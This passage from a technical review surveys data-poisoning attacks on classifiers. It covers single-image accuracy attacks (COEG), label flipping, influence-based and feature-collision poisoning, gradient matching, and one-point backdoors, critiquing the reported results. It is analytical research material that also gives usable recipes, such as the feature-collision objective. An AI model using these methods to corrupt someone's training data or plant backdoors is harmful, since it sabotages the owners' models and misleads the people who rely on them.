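4. Label the finished picture as the chosen class.

The attack alters a frog image so that the network scores it higher as a frog and lower as a deer, then labels it "deer". Zhao and Lao first wrote an objective that lowers the scores of all the other classes. They then kept only two classes to save computation, but the saving is probably small because one backward pass can also handle the full sum.

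Unlike DGM, COEG doesn't simulate the owner's update or measure the damage, so it takes much less computation and the attacker doesn't have to know the learning rate.

| | FL | DGM | COEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the picture | none | raises the clean loss after an update | raises the true class's score and lowers the chosen class's |
| Model's weights | not needed | needed | needed |
| Clean data | only the seed | a group of pictures | only the seed |
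| Owner's learning rate | not needed | needed | not needed |
| Work per round on CIFAR-10 | none | 3,072 extra updates in the original version | one gradient |

The attack removes deer features from a picture to make the network predict deer more often. Zhao and Lao hypothesise that if a picture contains only features of its true class, training on it under the false label forces the network to expand the chosen class's region as far as possible.

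A linear example with two pixels shows how this could work. Let the frog score be $4x_1 + x_2$ and the deer score $x_1 + 3x_2$, so the frog's lead is $3x_1 - 2x_2$. The seed $(0.6, 0.5)$ is a frog with a lead of 0.8. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the first step moves it to $(0.9, 0.2)$ and the second, after clipping, to $(1, 0)$, where the lead is 3.

Now the owner trains on one of these points, labelled "deer", until the point's lead falls to zero. Each gradient step subtracts a multiple of the point from the lead's coefficients $(3, -2)$. Training on the seed brings them to about $(2.21, -2.66)$, and training on the COEG point to $(0, -2)$. Another frog at $(0.9, 0.3)$ had a lead of 2.1. Its lead is still 1.2 after training on the seed, but −0.6 after training on the COEG point, so the model now classifies it as a deer. The COEG point requires a much larger change to the model before its own lead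 reaches zero, and that change also flips the predictions for other frogs.

This also suggests that FL may soon stop doing further damage because the network needs only a small change to fit an ordinary picture's false label.

Zhao and Lao tested whether the attack works, but not this explanation of why it works. They could have strengthened the true class and weakened the chosen class in separate experiments, or measured how far each picture moved the weights. COEG may also produce unusually large internal activations, which make the gradient larger and act partly like a higher learning rate.

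### The main results

Zhao and Lao attacked three trained networks: LeNet-5 on MNIST, Vgg-9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With only the poisoned point in the training set, an epoch is normally a single step. They say they started each attack at a learning rate close to the final rate of the network's original training, because a high rate can damage a model whatever picture it is trained on.

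On CIFAR-10, with "deer" as the chosen class, COEG raised the error from 20% to about 70% within 20 epochs. The reported CTT rate rose from 10% to about 60%. The baseline attacks added only about 8 points to the error and half a point to the CTT rate, even after 50 epochs. Most of the errors they added put pictures in classes other than deer.

The most impressive result is on ImageNet, where ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73% within 20 epochs of training on one picture. The CTT rate reached 85.60%, so the network put most photographs into a single class out of 1,000. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers 15.00% of the time, down from 92.02%. But there are no FL or DGM results for ImageNet, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from altering the picture.

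The numbers also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier one, Zhao and Lao reported a CIFAR-10 error above 80% and a CTT rate of 99% in under 20 rounds, while ImageNet accuracy fell to 2.15% in 10 rounds. The baseline attack also did better in that version, adding about 20 points to the error after 50 rounds. COEG is far ahead in both versions, but the size of its lead depends on details of the set-up.

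The CTT rate before any attack should be zero by definition, so the reported 10% is strange. The reported figures look more like the share of all test pictures, including real deer, that the model assigns to the chosen class. This share is about 10% for a good classifier with ten equally common classes. If that is what the figures measure, the share rose by about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

### Other seeds and labels

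Poisoning results can depend heavily on the choice of picture and label, so Zhao and Lao tried two MNIST seeds with the same false label and one CIFAR-10 seed with several false labels.

| Seed and false label | FL: error | FL: CTT | COEG: error | COEG: CTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 labelled 4 | 27.59% | 27.33% | 71.11% | 79.90% |
| MNIST, 6 labelled 4 | 19.00% | 32.85% | 85.50% | 85.85% |
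| CIFAR-10, average over labels | 27.44% | 16.30% | 78.87% | 79.20% |

COEG beat FL every time, but its error on MNIST differed by 14 points between seeds. The seed that was better for COEG was worse for FL when measured by error, but better for both when measured by CTT.

The FL result for the 6 can't be right as it stands, because the reported error is too low for a CTT rate of 32.85%. About nine tenths of MNIST test pictures are not 4s, so that rate implies an error of at least 29.6%. Even if the rate is the share of all pictures classified as 4s, the error must be at least about 23%. The CTT rate and the error may come from different points in training.

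The appendix also states that COEG's average CTT rate on CIFAR-10 was 65.9 points above FL's, but the averages it gives differ by 62.9 points. This is still more than the 51.4-point difference in error, so the conclusion that COEG is especially good at directing predictions to the chosen class holds.

Two seeds are very few. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran 100 trials per experiment with random classes and images. Success rates differed dramatically from those in the original papers, which used hand-picked class pairs. The study covered backdoors and attacks on single test images, so its numbers don't carry over to COEG, but COEG's results call for the same caution.

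### Lower learning rates and extra copies

A lower learning rate weakened COEG. The attack still harmed the model badly, but it was much less successful at steering predictions towards the chosen class. In a test that apparently used CIFAR-10, the error reached 54.8% and the CTT rate only 23.32%. If the CTT rate again starts at about 10%, the chosen class gained about 13 points while the error rose by about 36, so most of the new mistakes probably went to other classes.

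Zhao and Lao then duplicated the poisoned picture at the same low rate:

| Copies | DGM: error | DGM: CTT | COEG: error | COEG: CTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 11.52% | 54.8% | 23.32% |
| 100 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.1% | 16.8% |
| 500 | 22.6% | 10.6% | 41.1% | 16.5% |

Unsurprisingly, identical copies didn't help in the sole-point setting. COEG's weakening is harder to explain, but it could be due to variation between runs or some unreported difference in training.

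Zhao and Lao conclude that a poisoned dataset needs diversity. That is plausible, but they would have had to add different pictures to show it. Later attacks on accuracy did add different pictures. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, for example, presents a way to generate tens of thousands of poisoned points in coordination.

Zhao and Lao cite *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) as agreeing with them about the effect of the learning rate, but Wang and Chaudhuri studied a different question. They trained linear classifiers on a stream of examples and compared constant, slowly falling and rapidly falling learning rates. Their attacks worked best when the rate fell rapidly. They suspect this is because the first few examples, which arrive while the rate is high, then largely determine the final classifier. An attacker therefore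 benefits from a high rate when the poisoned point arrives, even if the rate is very low later.

### Why DGM did so little

DGM had reduced the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' digit network to chance, but it was a weak baseline here, most likely because of the learning rate.

FL allows a rough comparison of the two studies because it involves no optimisation, which one team might have done better than the other. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a single update on an ordinary mislabelled digit lowered accuracy by about 27 points. In Zhao and Lao's MNIST runs above, the same kind of attack added 18 to 27 points to an original error of 1%, but training could last dozens of epochs. One update in Yang and colleagues' experiment apparently changed the network about as much as many updates did in Zhao and Lao's.

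A small step could also weaken the gradient signal that DGM relies on. If the update hardly changes a fully trained network, the gradient of its clean loss stays close to zero.

A more precise comparison is difficult because Yang and colleagues don't report their learning rate, and Zhao and Lao describe theirs inconsistently for CIFAR-10. According to the schedule in their appendix, the network's original training ended at a rate of about 0.00002, but they describe 0.00005 as the lower rate in their comparison. The main runs must therefore have used a rate above 0.00005, which would not be very close to the final rate.

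The networks differed too. Yang and colleagues attacked a small fully connected network on MNIST and LeNet on CIFAR-10, whereas Zhao and Lao used LeNet-5 and the larger Vgg-9. Architecture can greatly affect an attack's success. When Schwarzschild and colleagues switched to ResNet-18, one backdoor attack's success rate fell from 69% to as low as 18%. But DGM had worked on a convolutional network in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, so convolution alone can't explain the difference in results.

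Longer training should have helped DGM, unless the attacker optimised the picture for one step and the owner then trained on it for 50. The best picture for the first step may not be the best for the whole run. Zhao and Lao don't say how many steps their version of DGM simulated, how many clean pictures it used or how long they optimised the poisoned picture, so a poor reimplementation is also possible.

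None of these explanations has been tested directly. Running both attacks on both pairs of networks over a range of learning rates would settle most of the question.

The final paper's comparison of COEG with published results unfairly favours COEG. It lists a fall in accuracy of about 80 points on MNIST for both COEG and Yang and colleagues, whose best result was a fall of 88. It also leaves out their CIFAR-10 result, a fall of about 51 points, which is roughly the same as COEG's in the sole-point setting. The evidence that COEG is stronger comes from running the attacks under the same conditions, and only at the fairly low learning rates that Zhao and Lao chose.

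### Would any single picture do this?

Zhao and Lao raise the objection that a network trained only on a picture labelled "deer" can be expected to start predicting "deer". They reply that FL and DGM also used a single picture and the same training strategy, but had only a limited effect.

I think the reply is right. The false label and the one-picture update were the same for FL and COEG, so the difference must come from the altered pixels. But this doesn't show that the one-picture update is harmless. Even training without an attack can bias a model in this way. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated (2024)* reports that when a pretrained network trains on only some of its classes, its scores become biased towards those classes, because it is given no examples of the others. The weights for the trained classes grow larger. Forcing all classes to have weights of equal size helped only slightly,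 so the direction of the weights must matter too.

An update on a single point is the extreme case, because it contains only one class. COEG seems to exploit this bias much better than an ordinary picture does. Measuring how much of the damage depends on the false label would also require training on the altered frog with its correct label, and on an ordinary deer labelled "deer".

The FL baseline could also have been stronger. Zhao and Lao picked the seeds arbitrarily, whereas El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi select the flip by its gradient. A fairer comparison would give FL the most damaging mislabelled picture in the dataset.

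### Mixing in clean pictures

Zhao and Lao also ran COEG with many poisoned pictures among clean ones. They retrained the CIFAR-10 network for 20 epochs on up to 1,000 pictures, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The chosen class was "airplane". The smallest poisoned share was 10%, so none of these runs tested a single poisoned point among clean data.

| Training pictures | Poisoned | FL: error | COEG: error | FL: CTT | COEG: CTT |
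|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 18.95% | 18.97% | 10.35% | 10.76% |
| 100 | 50 | 18.99% | 22.27% | 10.98% | 14.88% |
| 500 | 50 | 19.21% | 23.84% | 11.22% | 16.00% |
| 500 | 250 | 22.41% | 70.15% | 16.57% | 76.75% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 19.65% | 36.38% | 12.11% | 31.25% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 30.14% | 55.42% | 26.45% | 57.11% |

Ten COEG pictures among 90 clean ones had essentially no effect, since the network's error was already about 19% before the attack. The short training run is partly responsible. A set of 100 pictures fits in one batch, so 20 epochs are only 20 steps, compared with 160 steps for 1,000 pictures. The difference in steps probably explains why 50 poisoned pictures did about as much damage in a set of 500 as in a set of 100, though they were a much smaller share of it. It doesn't explain why, when half the pictures were poisoned, COEG did best with a set of 500.

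The learning rate also had a different effect here. With 500 training pictures, 20% to 40% of them poisoned, COEG caused a higher error at the lower learning rate. Zhao and Lao suggest that a higher rate also amplifies the effect of the clean pictures, which partly cancels the effect of the poisoned ones.

They also used mixed data for their attack on a single class. The attacker alters equal numbers of pictures from every class but gives a false label only to those from the victim class. They measured the effect by the change-from-target rate, the fall in the share of the victim class's pictures that the model gets right. With half of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures altered, the rate was 51.14% for trucks and at most 5.27% for any other class. When they flipped only the truck labels and altered no pictures, the rate for trucks was 8.01%.

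Plain label flipping can do much better than that. *Poisoned Acoustics (2026)* describes an attack on a classifier of vehicle sounds in which flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so if all the flipped labels belonged to trucks, roughly one truck in six was mislabelled. The model's overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, but even misclassifying every truck could have lowered it by only about three points.

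## Changing the prediction for one chosen input

An attack on a single target input is even harder to detect from a model's accuracy than an attack on one class, and the owner may never test that input. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one bag as safe. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loan applicant who poisons a lender's data to get their application approved.

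### Mislabelling the target input

The simplest method is to add the target input to the training data, labelled as the class the attacker wants the model to predict. If the model fits this label, the attack succeeds. The attacker doesn't have to work out how the poisoned point will affect the weights, because the owner's training lowers the loss on the false label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) call this a "straightforward one-shot attack" in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*.

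The flipped-label attack works only if the model can memorise the false label. If the target has a feature that no clean example has, training can give that feature a large weight in favour of the chosen class without changing any other prediction. If instead the model cannot distinguish the target from 100 correctly labelled examples, it must give all 101 the same probabilities. The training loss is then lowest when the false label gets a probability of 1/101, so the attack fails. Deep networks are usually closer to the first case because they have enough weights to fit almost any set of labels. But even a network with unlimited capacity can't fit two labels for the same input. If the clean data already contain the target with its correct label, the best fit gives each label a probability of one half.

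In the sole-point setting, only the size of the step matters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the required size, for another purpose, in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* Their "poisoning distance" is the smallest learning rate at which one gradient step on the mislabelled target makes the model assign it to the chosen class. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the reported averages for different pairs of classes range from 0.085 to 0.137. At a learning rate of 0.001, the one-step rule suggests that the owner would need roughly 100 steps.

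The attack also works on tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model that reads a whole table of labelled examples when making a prediction and infers the missing label from it, without any training on that table or change to its weights. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests on two of them, TabPFN and TabICL. Adding one copy of the target row with a wrong label flipped most of the correct predictions, and adding a few copies flipped almost all of them. A copy with the true label flipped almost none, so the false label must have caused the change. Predictions for other rows hardly changed. In TabPFN, the single poisoned row received less than half of the model's weighting on average, but it also drew weight towards genuine rows of the wrong class. An attacker with access to a live table could delete the row after the prediction, which would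 make the attack hard to trace.

To mislabel the target, an attacker must know the exact input in advance and control its label, which many attackers can't do. A loan applicant can realistically know the input, because they know what their own application will contain, but someone who will walk past a camera is less likely to know exactly what it will record. When the attacker does know the input, ordinary statistical guarantees offer little protection. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) points out that these guarantees assume the training data and the test example are independent. An attacker who poisons the data with a particular test example in mind breaks that assumption.

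The second requirement rules out the attack wherever someone checks the labels, because a reviewer who sees a photograph of a fish labelled "dog" will correct it. The attacker then needs a poisoned image that looks like a dog but has the same effect on the model as the mislabelled fish.

### Altering one training image

Koh and Liang made the first attack of this kind on an accurate neural network. They left every label correct and changed the pixels of an image that was already in the training set. To find out which way to change them, they extended the influence function to give the slope of the target's loss with respect to each pixel of a training image $x$:

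$$-\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\partial^2 L(x, y)}{\partial w\,\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L(x_t, y_t)$$

This is the derivative that the direct gradient method uses, with two changes. The target's loss replaces the loss on a group of clean pictures, and $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}$ replaces the learning rate, since the owner retrains fully. Koh and Liang ran 100 rounds per target. In each round, they moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the target's loss, cut the change back to a strict limit, and retrained the model.

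The model was Inception v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and they retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 900 images of each. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately:

| Training images altered, out of 1,800 | Targets that changed class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 335 of 591 (57%) |
| 2 | 77% |
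| 10 | all but one |

The changes were invisible. Each altered image had to keep the same 8-bit representation as the original, so no pixel could move by a full grey level. Taken literally, this limit would make the attack hard to carry out, because saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would restore the original. The attacker would have to supply pixel values at higher precision. Shafahi and colleagues describe Koh and Liang's limit differently, as 2 grey levels out of 255, and a change of that size would survive being saved in that format.

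The attack changed the image's features far more than its pixels. In pixel space, the altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class centre. In the space of the features that feed the last layer, it moved by about the average distance in that space. Koh and Liang found that the attack pushed the image in a direction in which the training images vary little, which made the model overfit in that direction. They expected the attack to become harder with more training images.

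Ambiguous training images were the most effective to poison. One particularly effective image showed both a dog and a fish. Before the attacker changed anything, the model gave its label a probability of only 77%, the lowest in the training set, which left a substantial gap between the prediction and the label.

Researchers still use the approach, but with many more altered examples. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate influence functions to compute small changes to training documents. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, altering 100 images, or 0.2% of the training data, could compete with inserting explicit poison. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), the method works reliably only on images, and its effects on transformers and language models fade as training continues.

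### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues used the difference between pixels and features more directly. In transfer learning, the last layer receives only an image's features $h(x)$, so two images with the same features are identical inputs to that layer. Training the layer on a correctly labelled image of a dog that has the same features as the target fish therefore has the same effect as training it on the target fish labelled "dog".

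To make such an image, the attacker starts from a seed image $x_0$ of the chosen class and solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert h(x) - h(x_t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the target $x_t$. The second keeps its pixels close to the seed, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The procedure alternates two steps:

1. Move the image a small distance $\lambda$ against the gradient of the first term, which gives $\hat x$.
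2. Move it part of the way back to the seed: $x \leftarrow (\hat x + \lambda\beta x_0)/(1+\lambda\beta)$. With $\lambda\beta = 0.1$, it goes back one eleventh of the way.

The two terms conflict less than one might expect because a feature depends on many pixels. Suppose a feature is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. Raising or lowering every pixel by 2 grey levels, whichever helps, changes the feature by 200. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the feature by about 2. In both cases, a person sees a slightly noisy picture of a dog.

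Human inspection is a weak defence against such images. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were still correct. (This is a different Han from the one who studied BERT.)

Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on the same network and task as Koh and Liang, but added one image to the 1,800 instead of altering one of them. They retrained the last layer from random weights for 100 epochs. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target, and the model assigned the target to the chosen class every time. Its median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test images, initially 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at most. The attack also succeeded every time when no pixel could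 change by more than 2 grey levels.

### How the boundary turns

The clean model would classify the poisoned image as a fish, because its features lie among those of the fish. But the image is labeled "dog", so training tilts the decision boundary until the image is on the dog side, and the target ends up there too. Shafahi and colleagues compared the weights with those of a model trained without the poisoned image and found that the boundary had turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first epoch.

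The boundary can turn by 23 degrees while the model loses only 0.2 points of accuracy because the clean images hardly vary in some directions, and a layer with 2,048 features has many such directions. Suppose, for example, that a model has two features and its score is the first one, with positive scores for dogs. Most dogs lie near $(5, 0)$ and most fish near $(-5, 0)$, but the target is an unusual fish at $(-1, 3)$. Turning the boundary by 23 degrees, so that the second feature also counts, changes the score to $0.92x_1 + 0.39x_2$. The typical dog and fish now score 4.6 and −4.6 instead of 5 and −5, so their labels stay the same, but the target's score rises from −1 to 0.25, so the model labels it a dog.

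For the attack to work, the last layer must be able to fit the poisoned label in the first place. Here it had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training examples. If we ask for a particular score on each example, we get 1,801 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns. As long as no example's features are a combination of the others', these equations have a solution for any labels whatever, including the poisoned one. The target then has to follow. Write $m$ for the poisoned image's score in favour of the chosen class and $w$ for the weights. The target's score is at least

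$$m - \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h(x_t) - h(x_p)\rVert$$

so if the two images are close enough in feature space, fitting one label settles both predictions. Shafahi and colleagues stopped optimising once the distance fell below 3, which was the smallest distance between any two training images.

They say that a success rate of 100% is not generally possible in transfer learning and depends on this surplus of weights. When they added cats as a third class, which raised the number of clean training images to 2,700, the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets they tried. They explain this by counting the weights of all three classes together, 6,144 in total. That count overstates the capacity available, because each class's score has only 2,048 weights and has to cover all the examples. The layer could still fit the labels because a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score,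 not a particular score. As a rule of thumb, a two-class linear classifier can fit almost any labels on up to about twice as many examples as it has weights.

Feature collision does much worse with more data and fewer features. Xu and colleagues used it on a ResNet-18 with frozen layers, which has 512 features, and retrained the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which they had altered 25 (1%). The attack succeeded on 28.4% of the targets they expected to be easy and 1.2% of those they expected to be hard. Several things differed from the dog-and-fish experiment, including the pretraining data and the number of classes, but the last layer's lower capacity to memorise individual images is probably an important reason.

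The attacker also needs the owner's feature extractor, or something very close to it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes feature collision as well suited to transfer learning but brittle when the attacker doesn't know the architecture and training settings. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) presents a stronger method that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. In a transfer-learning test on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, this method succeeded every time, while feature collision succeeded 49% of the time. When the owner used a different feature extractor, its success rate fell to 10.5%, and every other method tested succeeded less than 2% of the time.

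### Why one image fails when every layer trains

Shafahi and colleagues then let all the layers train. They used a small version of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, already trained on CIFAR-10. They made a poisoned frog image whose features matched those of a target airplane image, added it to the clean data and continued training for ten epochs. The attack failed because the network learned to classify the poisoned image as a frog but still classified the target as an airplane.

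The earlier layers had changed so that the poisoned image's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the decision boundary had hardly moved. Feature collision relies on a faint pattern of pixels that the early layers respond to as if it were part of an airplane. Real airplanes don't contain this pattern, so the network can stop responding to it with little effect on its other predictions. Training on such images with correct labels is a known defence, called adversarial training, against inputs that attackers have altered to fool a finished model.

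The first-order rule leads to the same conclusion, because the similarity of two inputs depends on every layer that trains. The poisoned frog and the airplane matched in the features that feed the last layer, but their pixels and early activations still differed, so a training step on the frog need not have the same effect on the airplane. A mislabelled copy of the target doesn't have this weakness, because identical images match at every layer. The failure of the single frog is therefore evidence about poisoned images that must look correctly labelled, and it does not rule out a one-point attack by someone who can set the label.

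To make the attack work with correct labels, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each seed image, which they call watermarking:

$$x_0 \leftarrow \gamma\, x_t + (1-\gamma)\,x_0$$

With an opacity $\gamma$ of 0.3, the blended image is 30% target and 70% seed. The poisoned image and the target therefore share real visual content that is harder for the early layers to discard. One such image was still not enough for a reliable attack. With 50, each made from a different seed, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials.

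| | Only the last layer trains | Every layer trains |
|---|---|---|
| Network and task | Inception v3, dogs and fish | small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 |
| Poisoned images | 1 | 50 |
| Target blended into the images | no | yes, at 30% opacity |
| Success rate | 100% | about 60% |
| Turn of the decision boundary | 23 degrees on average | a fraction of a degree |
| What moves the target across | the boundary turns | the target's own features change |

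The attack failed in tests that left out the watermark or the optimisation, or that made all 50 images from the same seed. The last failure matters for a one-point attack because the network can evidently learn to recognise one picture's trick, and a single image gives it only one trick to learn.

Some later results with 50 images look better, but they also depend on the set-up. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated an end-to-end feature-collision attack with 50 poisoned images, and it succeeded in 92% of trials. The rate fell to 51% when the network had been trained in a more usual way, with plain gradient descent and random flips and crops of the images. Some of the poisoned images were also unconvincing. One cat was unrecognisable, so a human reviewer might well have removed it.

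Geiping and colleagues avoid the weakness of feature collision by imitating the mislabelled target in every layer. They compute the gradient the target would produce with the false label, then alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction. An ordinary training step on these images then has much the same effect on the target as a step on its mislabelled copy. They used this method to change the prediction for a chosen image in a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on ImageNet. They altered 0.1% of the training images, which is still more than a thousand, by less than 8 grey levels per pixel.

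### Some targets are much easier than others

Some targets are much easier to attack than others, which an average success rate doesn't show. When Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned frog images to attack airplane images, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes but on 70% of those the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. An unusual airplane has few others near it to keep the boundary, or its own features, from shifting.

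Xu and colleagues examined the differences on a much larger scale. They used the gradient-matching attack on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch and altered 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images). In their first test, they tried to move each of 100 airplane pictures to every other class, and repeated each attack with eight random starts. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

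Hard targets were partly predictable from how often clean models classified each test picture correctly, counted over all the epochs of 100 training runs. A picture that the models learn early and never forget should be hard to poison.

| Attack | Hardest targets | Easiest targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, training from scratch, airplanes, 1% altered | 47.28% | 93.83% |
| Gradient matching, training from scratch, dogs, 0.1% altered | 26.3% | 66.2% |
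| Bullseye Polytope, last layer only, 1% altered | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| Feature collision, last layer only, 1% altered | 1.2% | 28.4% |

The gap for training from scratch is probably somewhat too large, because some of the easiest targets are pictures that clean models already get wrong. In a related analysis, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and chosen class because the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted, but the averages above apparently include such cases. The last-layer experiments avoid this problem because they used only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training.

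The model's final confidence would be easier to check, but it wasn't a useful sign of whether a prediction was safe from the attack. In one comparison, airplanes that were slightly harder for the models to learn had an average final confidence of 99.99%, and the attack changed the prediction to "bird" for 90.5% of them. The airplanes that the models had learned most reliably had a slightly lower average confidence, 99.85%, but the attack succeeded on only 46.8% of them.

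The prediction method separates the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary pictures. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between a picture's learning record and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. The method failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test the attack succeeded on 65.6% of the targets predicted to be hard and 25.0% of those predicted to be easy. Xu and colleagues suspect that the network had too few images per class to learn them well. None of these experiments used a single poisoned image. But as the researchers altered fewer images of other classes to attack pictures of dogs, the success rate fell much faster for the hard targets, so an attacker with only one poisoned image would presumably depend even more on an easy target.

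### How few labels must change

Gupta and colleagues study how many training labels an attacker has to flip to change one prediction of a linear classifier. They define a dataset's robustness for a target input as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and also assigns the target to the chosen class. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works, and they calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

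To find an upper bound on the number of flips needed, they add enough copies of the mislabelled target to outnumber all the other examples, then train a classifier on the result. The copies more or less force the classifier to predict the false label for the target. They then remove the copies and count the training examples that this classifier gets wrong. Flipping those labels would make all the remaining labels match the classifier's predictions, so the attacker never needs more flips than that.

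In the most striking example, flipping two training labels is enough to make a linear classifier read a particular handwritten 0 as a 4. Over all the test digits in that dataset, the upper bound on the number of flips needed to change a prediction averaged about 11 of 1,404 labels. Across 15 datasets, this average ranged from about 1% of the labels to about 31%, with the highest for a set of loan applications.

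The count can overstate how many flips an attack needs, because it includes every training example that the classifier gets wrong, even those that any linear classifier would get wrong without an attack. On messy data such as the loan applications, many of the 31% may have nothing to do with the target. The count can also be too low, because the definition only requires that a suitable classifier exists, not that the owner's training will find it. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, the target ended up in the chosen class almost every time on several datasets. The flips worked least often on the digits, only 17% of the time, although that dataset had seemed to need the fewest flips.

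### A new photograph of the same object

In most of these experiments, the attacker knows the exact target input. That is realistic for a fixed file or a row in a table, but photographs of the same physical object vary. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the attack still works when the view changes. They used about 100 photographs of each of 20 cars, taken from all sides, and altered CIFAR-10 training images with the method of Geiping and colleagues. When the attacker had only one photograph of the car, the attack worked mainly on views from a similar angle.

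With ten photographs from different angles and 1% of the training images altered, the attack did much better, succeeding on 82.40% of the unseen photographs when the owner trained a ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues raised this to 90.13% by matching the length of the target's gradient as well as its direction. Otherwise, a poisoned image's gradient may point the right way but be too small to outweigh the clean data. The improvement was largest on a small convolutional network, where success rose from 30.38% to 76.48%. In a separate test with other objects and a subset of ImageNet, where the lighting and background also changed, the improved method succeeded on 54.92% of the unseen photographs.

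The attack's success depends on details of the owner's training that an attacker might not know. When the attacker expected the owner to flip and crop the CIFAR-10 images at random but the owner didn't, the success rate on ResNet-18 fell to 33.57% for the improved method and 12.14% for the original.

These attacks all used hundreds of poisoned images. The closest single-image result comes from Koh and Liang, who tried to make their model misclassify 30 photographs of one dog in different poses and places. Altering one training image flipped the prediction for 16 of them. But they had optimised that image on all 30 photographs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have worked on a new photograph.

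## One poisoned point among many clean ones

In the logistic example with weights $(2, 0)$, one step on the point $(1, 1)$, falsely labelled negative, lowered the score of $(0.5, 1)$ by 1.321 and changed its class. If that point is instead in a batch with 99 clean ones, the owner's algorithm averages the 100 gradients, so the poisoned point has a hundredth of its earlier effect and lowers the score by only 0.013.

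This dilution is the main reason why one bad example usually does little harm, but there are ways around it.

### How clean examples push back

Owners train for many steps, and if the clean points had no effect, 100 averaged steps would bring the score to about −0.14 and change the input's class. The outcome therefore depends largely on how strongly the clean points counteract the poisoned one, and in a trained model their effect is small at first. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the gap between prediction and label is only 0.01. Ninety-nine such gaps add up to 0.99, close to the poisoned point's gap of 0.881, so the poisoned point is 1% of the batch but supplies 47% of the total gap. If the model is exactly at the optimum for the clean data, the clean gradients cancel completely, and the poisoned point alone determines the direction of the first step.

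The resistance from the clean points grows once the weights move. A gap of 0.01 corresponds to a score of 4.6 in favour of the right class. If training on the poisoned point lowers the scores of all 99 clean points to 4.0, each gap rises to 0.018 and their total to 1.78, about twice the poisoned point's gap.

But a clean example counteracts the attack only if it resembles the poisoned point. The input $(1, -1)$ is perpendicular to $(1, 1)$, so a thousand clean examples at $(1, -1)$ would not slow the attack at all. An attacker can therefore look for a direction in which clean inputs have only small components.

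They can also use a longer input vector. In a linear model the gradient is proportional to the input, so the point $(100, 100)$ lowers the score of $(0.5, 1)$ by 1.5 even after averaging over 100 examples. The gap can't exceed 1, but the model doesn't limit the length of an input. Ordinary-looking poison has neither advantage, which may be why ten of Zhao and Lao's altered pictures had no effect among 90 clean ones.

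If the owner makes one pass through the data in batches of 100, the poisoned point contributes to one training step, where its gradient has a weight of 1/100, whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a billion. Adding clean data therefore weakens the attack only through the other steps, and only if those steps change the same parameters as the poisoned one.

### A trigger in a direction that clean data don't use

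A backdoor attack takes advantage of this. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to an input at the time of use. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in a picture or an odd phrase in a text. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

In 2025, Peinemann and colleagues proposed the one-poison hypothesis, that an attacker with limited knowledge can use a single poisoned point to plant a backdoor that always works and hardly affects ordinary predictions. They proved it for linear classification and linear regression, and extended the proof to some neural networks in a 2026 revision.

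For classification, the owner trains a linear model with score $w \cdot x$ by minimising

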